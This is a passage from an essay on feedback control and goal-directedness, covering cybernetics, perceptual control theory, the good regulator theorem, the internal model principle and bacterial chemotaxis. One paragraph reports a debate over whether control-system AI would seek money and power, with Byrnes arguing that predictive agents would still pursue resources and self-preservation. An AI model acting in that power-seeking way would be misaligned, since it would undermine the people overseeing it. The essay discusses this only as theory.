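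A goal in this sense can differ from the behaviour's function, or what it is good for. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lights show that they keep the light around them roughly constant, so constant light is the goal. Wright thought the function was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha says it is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but the function still differs from the goal. The feedback loop responds to light, and natural selection favoured it because of something that varies with light. Similarly, a household thermostat responds to the temperature of its own sensor, while the people in the house want to be comfortable.

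The biologist Ernst Mayr agreed that many biological processes are goal-directed but denied that feedback makes them so. According to Okasha, Mayr held that a process has a goal if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint, and that feedback only makes the process more precise. The program exists before the process begins, so this account also avoids backward causation. Nagel replied that the knee reflex is programmed but has no goal, and that people judge whether a process is goal-directed without seeing its program. Okasha finds the second reply weak because it confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. Nagel's own view may involve a similar confusion, since persistence and plasticity could be excellent evidence that a process has a goal without being what makes it goal-directed.

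Biologists still use the two criteria, persistence and plasticity. *Mind Everywhere*, which defends talk of goals in groups of cells, treats them as enough for the lowest forms of intelligence. It reserves consciousness and problem-solving for higher forms.

### Whose goal, and which one?

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the 1943 definitions of Rosenblueth and colleagues almost line by line. If behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, then a motionless object behaves whenever other things move around it. They also defined a goal by a "correlation" with another object without saying what they meant by the word. Taylor noted that, in ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. The missing definition is a serious gap because a boulder that rolls downhill and stops against a tree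 has also reached a definite spatial relation to another object.

Taylor's deeper complaint was that nobody can pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly referring to human purposes. Of all the states a torpedo passes through, the collision with the ship stands out because people wanted to sink the ship. Taylor's own account explained purposes by desires and beliefs, in a broad sense of both words. In this sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about the chair.

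Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied to Taylor with some exasperation that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". Taylor granted that their reply cleared up some difficulties but thought fundamental ones remained.

The wording of the 1943 paper supports Taylor on one important point. Rosenblueth and colleagues first defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that may be interpreted as directed to a goal, then offered control by the error as a more precise notion. But they defined the error as the distance from "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so an observer has to interpret the behaviour before there is any error to measure. If a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C and someone interprets its goal as 25 °C, the room has a constant error of 5 °C and the thermostat controls the temperature badly.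 Ruling out that interpretation requires something other than the observer's reading.

Persistence and plasticity seem to identify a system's goal, because a thermostat returns the room to 20 °C and never to 25 °C. However, they identify the goal only when the system succeeds. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the case of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges, perhaps because there is no mouse in the house. The cat's behaviour surely has a goal, but there is no outcome that the cat reaches from various starting points, and no signal from a mouse guides it. A torpedo in an empty sea presents the same problem for the 1943 definition, which requires signals from the goal.

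If the system need not reach its goal, then, as Scheffler pointed out, it is unclear which goal it has. A cat crouching at a hole could be waiting for a mouse or for a bird. Tugby calls this underdetermination, since the cat's behavior fits indefinitely many goals equally well.

Successful systems have a similar problem. The thermostat that keeps the room at 20 °C also keeps the water pipes from freezing, warms the neighbour's wall and keeps the candles on the shelf from melting. It produces all these results from many starting points and despite disturbances, so the definitions of persistence and plasticity do not by themselves determine which one is the goal.

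Other philosophers, among them Douglas Ehring and Lowell Nissen, raised the problem of systems that rarely or never succeed. Nissen called theories like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories because they identify a goal from a record of reaching it. The machine in the 1943 paper that overshoots the light further each time would have no such record. A theory of goals should distinguish this machine from one that moves at random.

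One repair is to consider what the system would do in other circumstances. Scheffler's cat would have pursued a mouse if one had appeared, following it round obstacles, but perhaps would have stayed where it was if a bird had flown past. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield discussed this repair in 1976, and it works well for the cat. But Tugby argues that the obvious ways of stating it precisely are open to counterexamples or become empty, as similar definitions did in the debate about dispositions such as fragility.

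A vase packed in thick foam is fragile, but it would not break if someone dropped it. Similarly, if the cat's owner would grab the cat the moment a mouse appeared, the cat would not pursue the mouse, although catching one is still its goal. Adding "unless something interfered" to the definition does not solve the problem. If "interfered" covers anything that stops the cat from pursuing its goal, the definition is circular. If it covers anything that stops the pursuit, then any object would pursue any outcome unless something interfered. Many philosophers responded by treating dispositions as real properties that no list of "would" statements can replace. Tugby explores treating goals the same way, since they might be a kind of disposition or power. That would give up the original aim of explaining goals in other terms.

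### Powers and the reference signal

William Powers, who devised the test for the controlled variable, looked for the goal inside the system. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he argued that psychologists had misunderstood control theory partly because of a diagram in Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics*. In the diagram, an arrow labeled "input" enters from the left and meets the feedback at a subtractor. The difference between the input and the feedback drives the system, and an arrow labeled "output" leaves on the right. Psychologists took the input to be a stimulus, such as a light or a sound, and the output to be the response.

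Powers pointed out that the arrow on the left is the reference, or set point. Engineers draw it as an input because people have to be able to set it, as a householder sets a thermostat. An animal's reference signals come from processes inside it and cannot be set from outside, and Powers wrote that another name for such a signal "is purpose". The senses belong at the point where the feedback path leaves the output, and the diagram omits disturbances. Powers proposed to relabel the outgoing arrow "irrelevant side effects", because the action's effects on the world matter to the system only if they come back through the senses.

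The central claim of the resulting theory, called perceptual control theory, is that control systems control what they sense and vary their actions as much as necessary to do so. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that consequences control behaviour. Powers thought this was close but described the relationship from the observer's side, and that for the animal, behaviour exists to control the consequences that affect it.

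Powers also rejected the complaint that this view is a mere analogy between people and machines. Before the 1930s, people did many of the jobs that automatic controllers later took over, such as adjusting a valve to keep a meter at a set reading. Engineers had to work out what the human operator was doing before they could build a device to do it, so they modeled the device on the operator's behavior.

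#### A tracking task

The standard laboratory example is compensatory tracking. A person watches a cursor on a screen and moves a handle to keep the cursor next to a mark, while the apparatus pushes the cursor about unpredictably. The person sees only the cursor, whose position depends on the handle and the disturbance together. Powers treats such cases with two equations, one for the system and one for its environment. If we take the simplest version of each, we get

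h = G(r − c)

c = h + d

Here c is the position of the cursor in centimetres to the right of the mark, h is the handle's contribution, d is the disturbance, r is the person's reference and G is the gain. Solving the pair gives

c = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

h = G(r − d) / (1 + G)

Suppose the gain is 49 and the person wants the cursor at the mark (r = 0). If the disturbance pushes the cursor 10 cm to the right, the handle pushes it 9.8 cm to the left, and the cursor ends up only 0.2 cm from the mark. The handle's movements are almost a mirror image of a disturbance that the person cannot see, as the controller's output was in Kennaway's simulation.

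The slope of handle position plotted against the disturbance depends far more on how the handle is connected to the cursor than on the person holding it. An experimenter who thinks in terms of stimulus and response might find a slope of −0.98 and take it for a fact about the person. But a person with twice the gain would produce a slope of −0.99. If each centimetre of handle movement instead moved the cursor only half a centimetre, the slope would roughly double, to −1.92, without any change in the person.

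The calculation assumes that the loop is stable and settles quickly compared with changes in the disturbance. Powers states this assumption and calls the approach quasi-static. The approach leaves out the delays that can turn a high gain into growing oscillations, and engineers who design controls for pilots need to know about those delays.

Powers criticised the usual tracking experiment for a different reason. Experimenters call the distance between cursor and mark "error", but it is an error only relative to the position they want. The person could just as easily keep the cursor 3 cm to the right of the mark. With r = 3 and the same gain, the 10 cm disturbance leaves the cursor at 3.14 cm. The person is controlling the cursor well, but the experimenter would score this as a failure. A navigator similarly steers several degrees east of the intended course to allow for the difference between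 magnetic and true north. Experimenters avoid the problem by telling people where to hold the cursor, so they never notice that people can choose a different position.

Success in a tracking task shows that people can act as control systems when they are given something to control and a handle to control it with. Few would deny this, and it does not show that people act this way when they argue, daydream or strike as fast as the snake does. Powers warned against assuming that every example of behaviour involves control.

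#### Catching a ball

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) classifies a cat's pursuit of a mouse as predictive. A fielder who runs to the spot where a high ball will land also seems to predict. In principle, though, the fielder could reach that spot by controlling a sensed quantity, without predicting where the ball will land.

Suppose a ball leaves the bat at 20 m/s upwards and 20 m/s forwards. If we ignore air resistance and take gravity as 10 m/s², it lands 80 m away after 4 seconds. Consider the tangent of the angle at which a fielder looks up at the ball, which is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance. For three fielders who stand still in the line of flight, it changes as follows:

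| Fielder's distance from the bat | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m (too near) | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 80 m (right place) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100 m (too far) | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

For a fielder standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises at a steady rate. The rise speeds up if the fielder is too near and slows down if the fielder is too far away. A fielder can therefore reach the ball without estimating where it will land, by running back when the rise speeds up and forward when it slows down. Anyone who keeps the rise steady until the ball comes down will be where it lands, even in a wind, because the ball's height falls to zero while the tangent does not, so the horizontal distance between fielder and ball must also fall to zero.

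It is hard to tell from behavior alone whether a fielder controls the tangent. If an experimenter used virtual reality to bend the ball's path in mid-flight, a fielder who had predicted the landing place only once would run to the wrong spot. A fielder who controlled the tangent would change course, but so would one who made a new prediction every tenth of a second.

#### How far the reference answers the objections

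If the goal is a reference inside the system, the system can have a goal without reaching it. The cat at the empty mousehole has a reference for something like the sight or feel of a caught mouse, whether or not there is a mouse. The thermostat is still set to 20 °C in the room where the temperature swings keep growing. Taylor's objection also loses much of its force, because a dial's setting, or the activity of certain neurons, is a physical fact that does not depend on an observer.

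The test for the controlled variable helps separate the goal from its side effects. To find out whether the thermostat controls the temperature of the pipes or the hall, we can wrap the pipes in an electric heating cable. The pipes get warmer and the furnace burns as much as before, so nothing is controlling their temperature. If we put the same heat into the hall, the furnace cuts back and the hall stays at 20 °C. The test is less useful for systems that fail, since it depends on finding disturbances that the system cancels. It also cannot rule out every alternative, because some other quantity may vary with the one the experimenter has in mind.

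There is a further difficulty with simple controllers. The proportional controller with a gain of 1 kW/°C and a set point of 20 °C did better when we added a fixed 3 kW to its output. Its formula was then

u = (20 − T) + 3

which is the same as

u = 23 − T

One could describe this device as having a set point of 20 °C and a fixed supply of heat, or as having a set point of 23 °C and no fixed supply. No experiment on the room can distinguish between these descriptions. There might be a dial inside the box that points to 20, but if only its markings identify the reference, then the reference again depends on what people meant by them. Integral control removes the ambiguity, because the output stops changing at only one temperature. So the reference is a definite feature of how some systems work, but in others it depends on how one writes the equation.

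Larger systems raise the question of where the reference comes from. In perceptual control theory the loops form a hierarchy, and *Living Control Systems* applies it to the behaviour of honey bees. *Agency* (2024) makes the hierarchy the basis of agency itself, describing action as nested control systems, from reflexes up to voluntary acts, in which higher levels set the goals of lower ones. For example, when a person feels cold and turns up the thermostat, one control system changes the set point of another.

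### Can feedback explain a whole mind?

In 2025 two writers disagreed at length about how much this kind of explanation can account for. In *The Mind in the Wheel*, the science blog Slime Mold Time Mold drew on Powers and tried to rebuild psychology on feedback loops, which it calls "governors". One governor compares the concentration of the blood with a target of roughly 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram, and its error signal is thirst. Others produce hunger, pain, fear and shame. Two governors control body temperature, one against cold and one against heat, which would explain how a sick person can feel hot and cold at once.

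According to Slime Mold Time Mold, an emotion is the error signal of a governor that drives outward behaviour. An error signal is recognisable because successful behaviour brings it to zero, as drinking does with thirst. Nobody acts to bring happiness to zero, so happiness is not an emotion by this definition. People get happiness from correcting an error, and they get more of it if the error is large and the correction quick, which is why walking into a warm lodge after a long winter hike feels so good. Governors vote on what to do next, and people differ in personality largely because their governors differ in strength.

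The strongest argument in the series is about a mouse in a cage whose temperature varies. A red lever warms the cage and a blue lever cools it. Suppose the mouse learns only how rewarding each lever is. On a hot day, it learns a low value for red, which makes the cage hotter, and a high value for blue. It keeps pressing blue until the cage is too cold and the value of blue has dropped to zero. It then presses neither lever, because red has only ever made things worse. A mouse that had learned what each lever does to the temperature would press red at once.

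Steven Byrnes, who works on the neuroscience of motivation and the safety of brain-like AI, replied in *Re SMTM* (2025) that this objection applies only to attaching value to levers. He thinks the brain attaches value to the consequences it expects in a given condition. A cold mouse can expect relief from the red lever, just as a donut can be rewarding to a hungry person and not to a full one. His reply seems right. Slime Mold Time Mold considers a version in which the mouse learns separate values for hot and cold cages, but rejects it because the mouse would need thousands of separate values. That only counts against a learner that cannot generalise, and the series also does not explain how its own governors would generalise.

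Byrnes agrees that the brain contains feedback loops and that finding the innate drives should be a priority, but disputes that the loops look like thermostats. The best-studied example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, the AgRP/NPY neurons. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, while hormones from the full gut and from fat tissue inhibit them. The neurons in turn play a large part in hunger and also affect heat production and pain tolerance. Byrnes readily calls this feedback control but finds no clear set point, comparator or error signal in it. In a note from July 2026, Byrnes connects the point to the literature on "settling points", which also figure in the debate about body weight.

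These neurons are also a problem for Powers, who identifies a system's purpose with its reference signal. If the system that makes animals eat has no distinct reference signal, then either hunger has no purpose or purposes need not be signals. The second option is far more plausible. But then we have to identify the goal from what the whole loop does, which brings back the difficulties about failure and competing goals.

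Byrnes also objects that anger and anxiety do not behave like error signals, since angry people often look for more reasons to be angry and anxious people dwell on what might go wrong. This is a good objection because it applies the blog's own criterion. Byrnes also asks why anyone would refrain from drinking now to avoid needing a toilet later, when the bladder's governor has no error yet. This objection is weaker, because Slime Mold Time Mold's governors also vote against actions that they predict will increase their errors.

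The most general objection is that one can invent a governor for anything. If pleasure is the correction of an error, then laughing must correct a shortage of laughter, and heroin a shortage of heroin. This is a new form of Scheffler's problem, because behaviour alone allows too many set points. To show that a drive is innate, Byrnes would want a hypothesis about a particular group of cells, with experiments that trace its connections or switch it on and off. The AgRP/NPY neurons meet this standard, and so does a recently discovered circuit for loneliness in rodents. Behavioural tests would rarely meet it. If people short of iodine came to prefer iodised salt, they might have an iodine governor, or they might just have learned to associate a certain taste with feeling better.

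Slime Mold Time Mold suggests that AI built from control systems would be safe because such systems do not grab for money and power as a system with an open-ended goal might. Byrnes's counterexample is a man named Joe, whose children a mobster has credibly threatened to kill in exactly ten years. Joe will try to get rich, befriend the police and stay alive himself, although he is as much a "cybernetic agent" as any other human being. His children are alive and well today, so if Joe is correcting an error at all, the word "error" must include predicted errors. A thermostat that responds only to the present temperature makes no such predictions.

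The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives feedback a more limited role, as the starting point from which agency evolved. In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) argues that because evolution cannot prepare an organism for every situation, some organisms are feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the circumstances, and monitor whether the action is working. A thermostat does only part of this, because it has one means to its end and never has to choose. In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello distinguishes the goal-directed agency of early vertebrates, the intentional agency of early mammals, the rational agency of early apes, and the shared agency of early humans, who could form joint goals. In his view, these kinds of agency differ in how self-regulation is organised, not just in the number of feedback loops.

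Others accept that feedback is important but draw different conclusions. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* credits cybernetics with making purpose respectable, but holds that it never fully captured agency because it did not explain how agents become less dependent on their immediate surroundings. *Biological agency* maintains that the concept of agency adds nothing to experimental biology, because complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection already explain everything the concept is supposed to explain. Tomasello could accept most of that explanation, and would presumably say that agents are some of those mechanisms.

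## The view that a regulator must contain a model

After the weather changes, the thermostat with integral action eventually supplies exactly as much heat as the room loses, although it doesn't sense the weather or the walls. One might conclude that it contains a model of them. In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved something stronger, that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. A few years later, control theorists proved a narrower result, the internal model principle. How much either result shows depends largely on what counts as a model.

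### The theorem of Conant and Ashby

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes regulation with three variables. S is the state of the system, which varies with fixed probabilities. R is the regulator's action. Z is the outcome, which is a function ψ(R, S) of the other two. A regulator is just a rule P(R|S), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

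The heated room provides a small example. Let S be the outdoor temperature, either 5 °C or −5 °C with equal probability, and let R be the heater's output. Z is the temperature at which the room settles:

| Outdoors | Heater at 3 kW | Heater at 5 kW | Heater at 7 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C | 40 °C |
| −5 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C |

A regulator is optimal, in their sense, if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

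H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. Conant and Ashby preferred it to the average size of the error because it also works for outcomes that people can only classify, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

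The proof relies on the fact that entropy falls whenever some probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one. Suppose the regulator supplies 5 kW on cold days but tosses a coin between 3 and 5 kW on mild days. The room is then at 20 °C with probability 3/4 and at 30 °C with probability 1/4, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always supplies 3 kW on mild days, the room is always at 20 °C and the entropy is zero. Any regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state can be improved in this way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a shift in either direction lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes such actions.

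The regulator could still mix actions that have the same outcome. A house might have two identical heaters and a regulator that tosses a coin to decide which one to run. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Without the coin, the outcome is the same and there is exactly one action for each state, so R is a function of S.

Conant and Ashby argued that their theorem would make model-building compulsory for engineers and give neurology a theoretical basis. They wrote, "There can no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment". Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists still cite the theorem for similar claims.

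### Why a function of the state is not yet a model

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks the original Good Regulator paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any in mathematics. People who build a model usually reconstruct a system's variables or structure from limited information about it. The regulator in the proof has nothing to reconstruct, because its rule, P(R|S), takes the system's state as input. It could copy S to its output and still count as a model of S.

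The regulator could even ignore the system, S. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator is a putter fixed at, say, 63 degrees. A constant is a function of the hole's location, so this putter satisfies the theorem, but it models nothing. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2024) also mentions constant regulators and concludes that the theorem is a neat result about random variables and entropy, not about models.

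The word "every" in the title is wrong too. Conant and Ashby themselves point out that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, though they dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. Thobani replies that the least random regulator need not be the simplest to build, because removing the noise may take extra work.

It is also doubtful that the theorem covers thermostats. In the discussion below Harwood's post, Richard Kennaway, whose simulations showed how control hides correlations, objects that a room thermostat measures the outcome Z and not the state S. Harwood suggests drawing a separate diagram of the loop for each moment. But even then the heater's output depends on the room's earlier temperature and not directly on the weather. Conant and Ashby believed that their theorem also applied to control by error, although they considered such control "primitive and demonstrably inferior"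 because the regulator responds only after something has gone wrong. They contrasted it with a cow in a stream of ice-cold air, whose skin senses the cold and whose blood gets warmer without cooling first.

The theorem's conclusion does hold for the thermostat with integral action once it has settled. The thermostat's output is then 0.2 × (20 − T_out) kW, an exact function of the outdoor temperature. This is the near-perfect correlation that misled the observer who had never heard of heaters. If that correlation makes the thermostat a model of the weather, then "model" means little more than "reliably correlated".

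### Low entropy at the wrong temperature

Another problem is that Conant and Ashby's criterion for success depends only on the entropy of the outcome. In the table, a regulator that supplies 5 kW on mild days and 7 kW on cold days keeps the room at exactly 30 °C. Its outcome has zero entropy, so by this criterion it is as good as one that keeps the room at 20 °C. Harwood repeats a more extreme example from Daniel Scholten's primer on the theorem, in which a thermostat reliably holds a room at 350 °F (177 °C).

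A reader pressed this objection against Harwood's sequel, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), arguing that hitting the wrong target precisely has no value. Harwood answered that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. A thermostat that is equally likely to leave the room at any temperature between −25 and 75 °C achieves an average of 25 °C, but nobody would want it. Thobani reports a similar defence from a reviewer, who suggested that Conant and Ashby may have thought that confining the outcome was the hard part and that where to confine it was a matter of taste.

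The defence is reasonable for a thermostat with a dial, which can easily be turned from 30 to 20 °C. But it still means that the theorem is about steadiness, not goals. Conant and Ashby began with a definition that did include a goal, a set G of good outcomes within which the regulator must keep Z, but they used entropy in the proof. The proof would fail with G, because a regulator could choose at random between different good outcomes and still succeed every time.

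### When a regulator really has to store a model

Harwood's generalisation removes the assumption of perfect knowledge. The regulator has only some evidence X about the state, such as a barometer reading without a view of the sky. Wentworth had proved a version of this for regulators that maximise expected utility but was unsure whether it held for those that minimise entropy. Entropy is harder because the best action for one reading can depend on the actions for other readings. Suppose mild and cold days are equally common, and the room is always at 20 °C on mild days and 30 °C on cold ones. The temperature then has zero entropy within each kind of day but one bit over the whole winter.

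Harwood proves that the result holds anyway. An optimal regulator without needless randomness responds differently to two readings only if they imply different probabilities for the state of the system. It therefore behaves as if it calculated P(S|X), the probability of each state given the reading, and then discarded the reading. Harwood stresses that this describes only the regulator's behaviour. A lookup table with the right entries could behave this way without calculating any probabilities.

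Wentworth's main repair covers what happens inside the regulator by adding memory. The regulator receives X, keeps some record M of it, and later receives a second input, Y, which determines the problem to solve. Suppose a caretaker reads the barometer in the evening and leaves a note for a colleague, who must decide in the morning whether to drain the pipes. If draining is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost is above 50%, the note needs only one word, "drain" or "don't". Readings that imply a 10% and a 30% chance both lead to "don't".

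Suppose the cost of draining varies and the caretaker does not know it in the evening. On some mornings it is worth draining the pipes at a 20% chance of frost, so the note must distinguish 10% from 30%. If the threshold can fall anywhere, the note must distinguish every chance of frost from every other. If paper is also scarce, so that the note must contain nothing superfluous, its content must be exactly equivalent to P(S|X), which is a model in a recognisable sense.

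Wentworth's proof assumes that the regulator makes optimal decisions, that information arrives at different times, that storing it uses limited resources, and that the later information can select enough different problems for the regulator to solve. A household thermostat faces the same problem every day, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model inside it. The argument is much more promising for animals, which gather information long before they know what they will need it for.

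*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) is about a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd that quantifies the information control requires. In the example with two kinds of day, a heater fixed at 3 kW leaves one bit of entropy in the room temperature, and removing it takes at least one bit of information about the weather. But a regulator can have that information without anything as elaborate as Wentworth's note.

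### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham showed what a controller for a linear system must contain if it is to cancel a whole class of disturbances exactly, and still do so when the system's properties change somewhat. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* states the general idea that the controller must contain a subsystem able to generate every disturbance in the class on its own. Sontag's earlier paper, *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, describes this principle as a "mold" for many theorems, each with its own technical assumptions.

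The integrator is the simplest case. A cold spell at a constant −5 °C is a constant disturbance d, and the equation that generates it is

dd/dt = 0

This equation has every constant as a solution, so it covers cold spells of any severity. If I is the integral term of the thermostat and e is the error, then

dI/dt = K_i e

When the error is zero, this becomes dI/dt = 0, the same equation as for the process that generates the disturbance. The integral term is therefore a copy of that process, and errors set it to the right value. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) describes the term as a memory of the outside signal, and any remaining error as improving that memory.

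A regulator needs something like a model because the error signal carries no information about how much heat to supply when the error is zero. To keep supplying the 5 kW that the room needs when it is −5 °C outdoors, the controller must use something it has stored. A proportional controller stores nothing, so it cannot hold the room at 20 °C.

The principle also predicts when an integrator will fail. Suppose the outdoor temperature falls steadily by 1 °C an hour and the heater is large enough to keep up. The heat required rises by 0.2 kW an hour, but the integral term stays constant at zero error. With K_i at 0.2, the term rises fast enough only if the room stays 1 °C too cold. The controller needs a second integrator to remove this error, because two in series can produce a steady rise with zero error.

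The daily cycle is harder still to cancel. If the outdoor temperature swings 5 °C either side of its average every 24 hours, the room temperature swings about 0.8 °C either side of 20 °C with the thermostat set to K = 1 and K_i = 0.2. To cancel the cycle exactly, the controller needs a part that keeps oscillating with a 24-hour period when the error is zero, which is in effect a clock. The controller can learn the size and timing of the swing from the error, but the period has to be right from the start unless something else adjusts it. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) investigates how far a controller can do without such exact matching. A constant disturbance doesn't raise the problem, because its equation, dd/dt = 0, has no parameters to get wrong.

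The model in an integrator consists only of one number, the extra heat the room now needs, and the assumption that this number will stay the same. It is not a model of the house, since the controller works over a wide range of leakiness and heat capacity. It also does not identify why the room needs the extra heat. An integral term of 5 kW could result from an outdoor temperature of −5 °C, or from an outdoor temperature of 5 °C and a house that leaks 0.33 kW per degree because someone has removed much of the insulation.

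### What the principle assumes

Wonham and others later developed a more abstract version that does not depend on linear equations. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out its four assumptions:

1. The whole consists of an environment, a plant (the thing that the controller regulates) and a controller. The environment affects the plant, but neither the plant nor the controller affects the environment.
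2. Regulation succeeds. From any starting point, the environment and plant eventually reach a set of target states and stay there for good.
3. While they are in the target states, the controller runs by itself, and its next state depends only on its present one.
4. In the long run, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system.

They also define a model precisely. For systems that run without input, M models X if every state of X corresponds to a state of M, every state of M is used, and the correspondence still holds as both systems advance in time. A dial that shows only minutes models a full clock, because letting the clock advance and then ignoring the hour gives the same result as ignoring the hour and then letting the minutes advance. A dial that shows only hours does not model a clock that advances minute by minute, because a reading of three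 does not determine whether the hour will be three or four a minute later.

The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including itself, once regulation has succeeded. The traditional conclusion that the controller models the environment also requires the fourth, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate in practice. They also consider the third quite strong, because a controller violates it if it has to keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of error. The on-off thermostat violates the third assumption even without noise, because it keeps the room in its target band of 19.5 to 20.5 °C only by continuing to sense the temperature and switch the heater. This version of the principle therefore does not apply to on-off thermostats, which are among the most common feedback controllers.

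Where the principle does apply, it may prove too little. In Thobani's main counterexample, a high wave throws a rock up a beach, or a low one drags it to the seabed, and the rock then stays where it is while high and low waves alternate. The rock's radioactive decay serves as a clock, so one can work out the height of the wave at any later time from the rock's position and its decay. With a suitable grouping of its states, the rock therefore models the waves. Harwood makes a related point in *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025) with two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Each satisfies the definition of a model of the other, but breaking the Brighton clock would not affect the one in Aberystwyth.

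Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that some agent or controller can use. The integrator meets this standard better than the rock does. Its stored value drives the heater, and if the value is wrong, the room temperature changes and corrects it. Whether "the heat loss will stay the same" counts as a prediction is partly a matter of taste. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) instead locates the model in an observer's interpretation of the agent.

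### How bacteria adapt

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* offers a test of the principle in a system that no engineer designed. It swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random new direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate rises, it tumbles less and so keeps going the same way. If the concentration then stays high, the bacterium returns to its original rate of tumbling within minutes. Biologists call this return perfect adaptation. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains that it allows the cell to respond to further changes at very different background levels without its receptors becoming saturated.

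The controlled variable is the activity of the receptors, which makes the cell tumble. Attractant lowers the activity. An enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which raises it again, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. In principle these effects could cancel because evolution had tuned every rate to exactly the right value. Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed in 1997 that no such tuning was necessary. In their model, CheR works at a constant rate, while CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors. If m is the amount of methylation and A the activity, a simplified version is

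dm/dt = r − bA

where r and b depend on the amounts of the two enzymes. Methylation stops changing only when A = r/b, and the concentration of attractant does not appear in that formula. More attractant lowers the activity, methyl groups build up, and they go on building up until the activity is back at r/b.

According to the model, a cell with the wrong amount of CheR should have a different resting activity, because r is different, but should still return exactly to that level after the attractant is added. Uri Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999 by varying the amount of CheR in bacteria from about half the normal level to about fifty times as much. The resting rate of tumbling and the time taken to adapt both changed greatly. But across the whole range, the rate of tumbling after adaptation stayed close to the rate before the stimulus, which would be very unlikely if adaptation depended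 on fine tuning.

In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that this mechanism is integral control, and *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* starts from this finding. The equation for m can be written as dm/dt = b(r/b − A), so methylation adds up the error over time, with r/b as the set point. Yi and colleagues also argued that a system needs integral control to adapt perfectly despite changes in its own parameters. According to *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, this robustness depends on the methylation reactions, not the rest of the signalling pathway. By the internal model principle, the methylation level is the cell's model of a constant background of attractant. It is literally a model, because the methyl groups are a physical record of the recent past that affects how the cell swims now.

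The evidence concerns a special case, however. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that integral feedback guarantees a return to the resting state only while the input stays constant. A bacterium swimming towards food keeps changing its own input, so its receptors may operate away from rest for much of the journey. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, note that most bacteria also have more complex pathways than *E. coli*. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in living cells and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough. The principle in its exact form does not require an integrator in a cell that only nearly adapts, or in a proportional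 thermostat with a high gain.

### Van Gelder and the Watt governor

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder uses Watt's steam governor to argue that regulation needs no internal representations. He compares two ways of keeping a steam engine at a steady speed. A computational governor would repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, and move it. It would need symbols for speed and pressure and rules for handling them. Watt's governor has only a spindle, two arms with heavy balls, and a linkage to the throttle.

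It seems natural to reply that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. When the spindle turns steadily, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = g/(lω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, hinged at the spindle, the angle is about 39° at 48 turns a minute and 57° at 57 turns a minute, so one could read the speed off the angle.

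Van Gelder rejects this reply. The formula holds only while the speed is steady, and the governor matters most when the speed is changing. At those times the arms lag behind or swing too far, and the same angle can occur at different speeds. The angle and the speed each affect how the other changes at every moment. Van Gelder thinks that the mathematics of coupled systems describes this relationship fully and that the word "representation" adds nothing.

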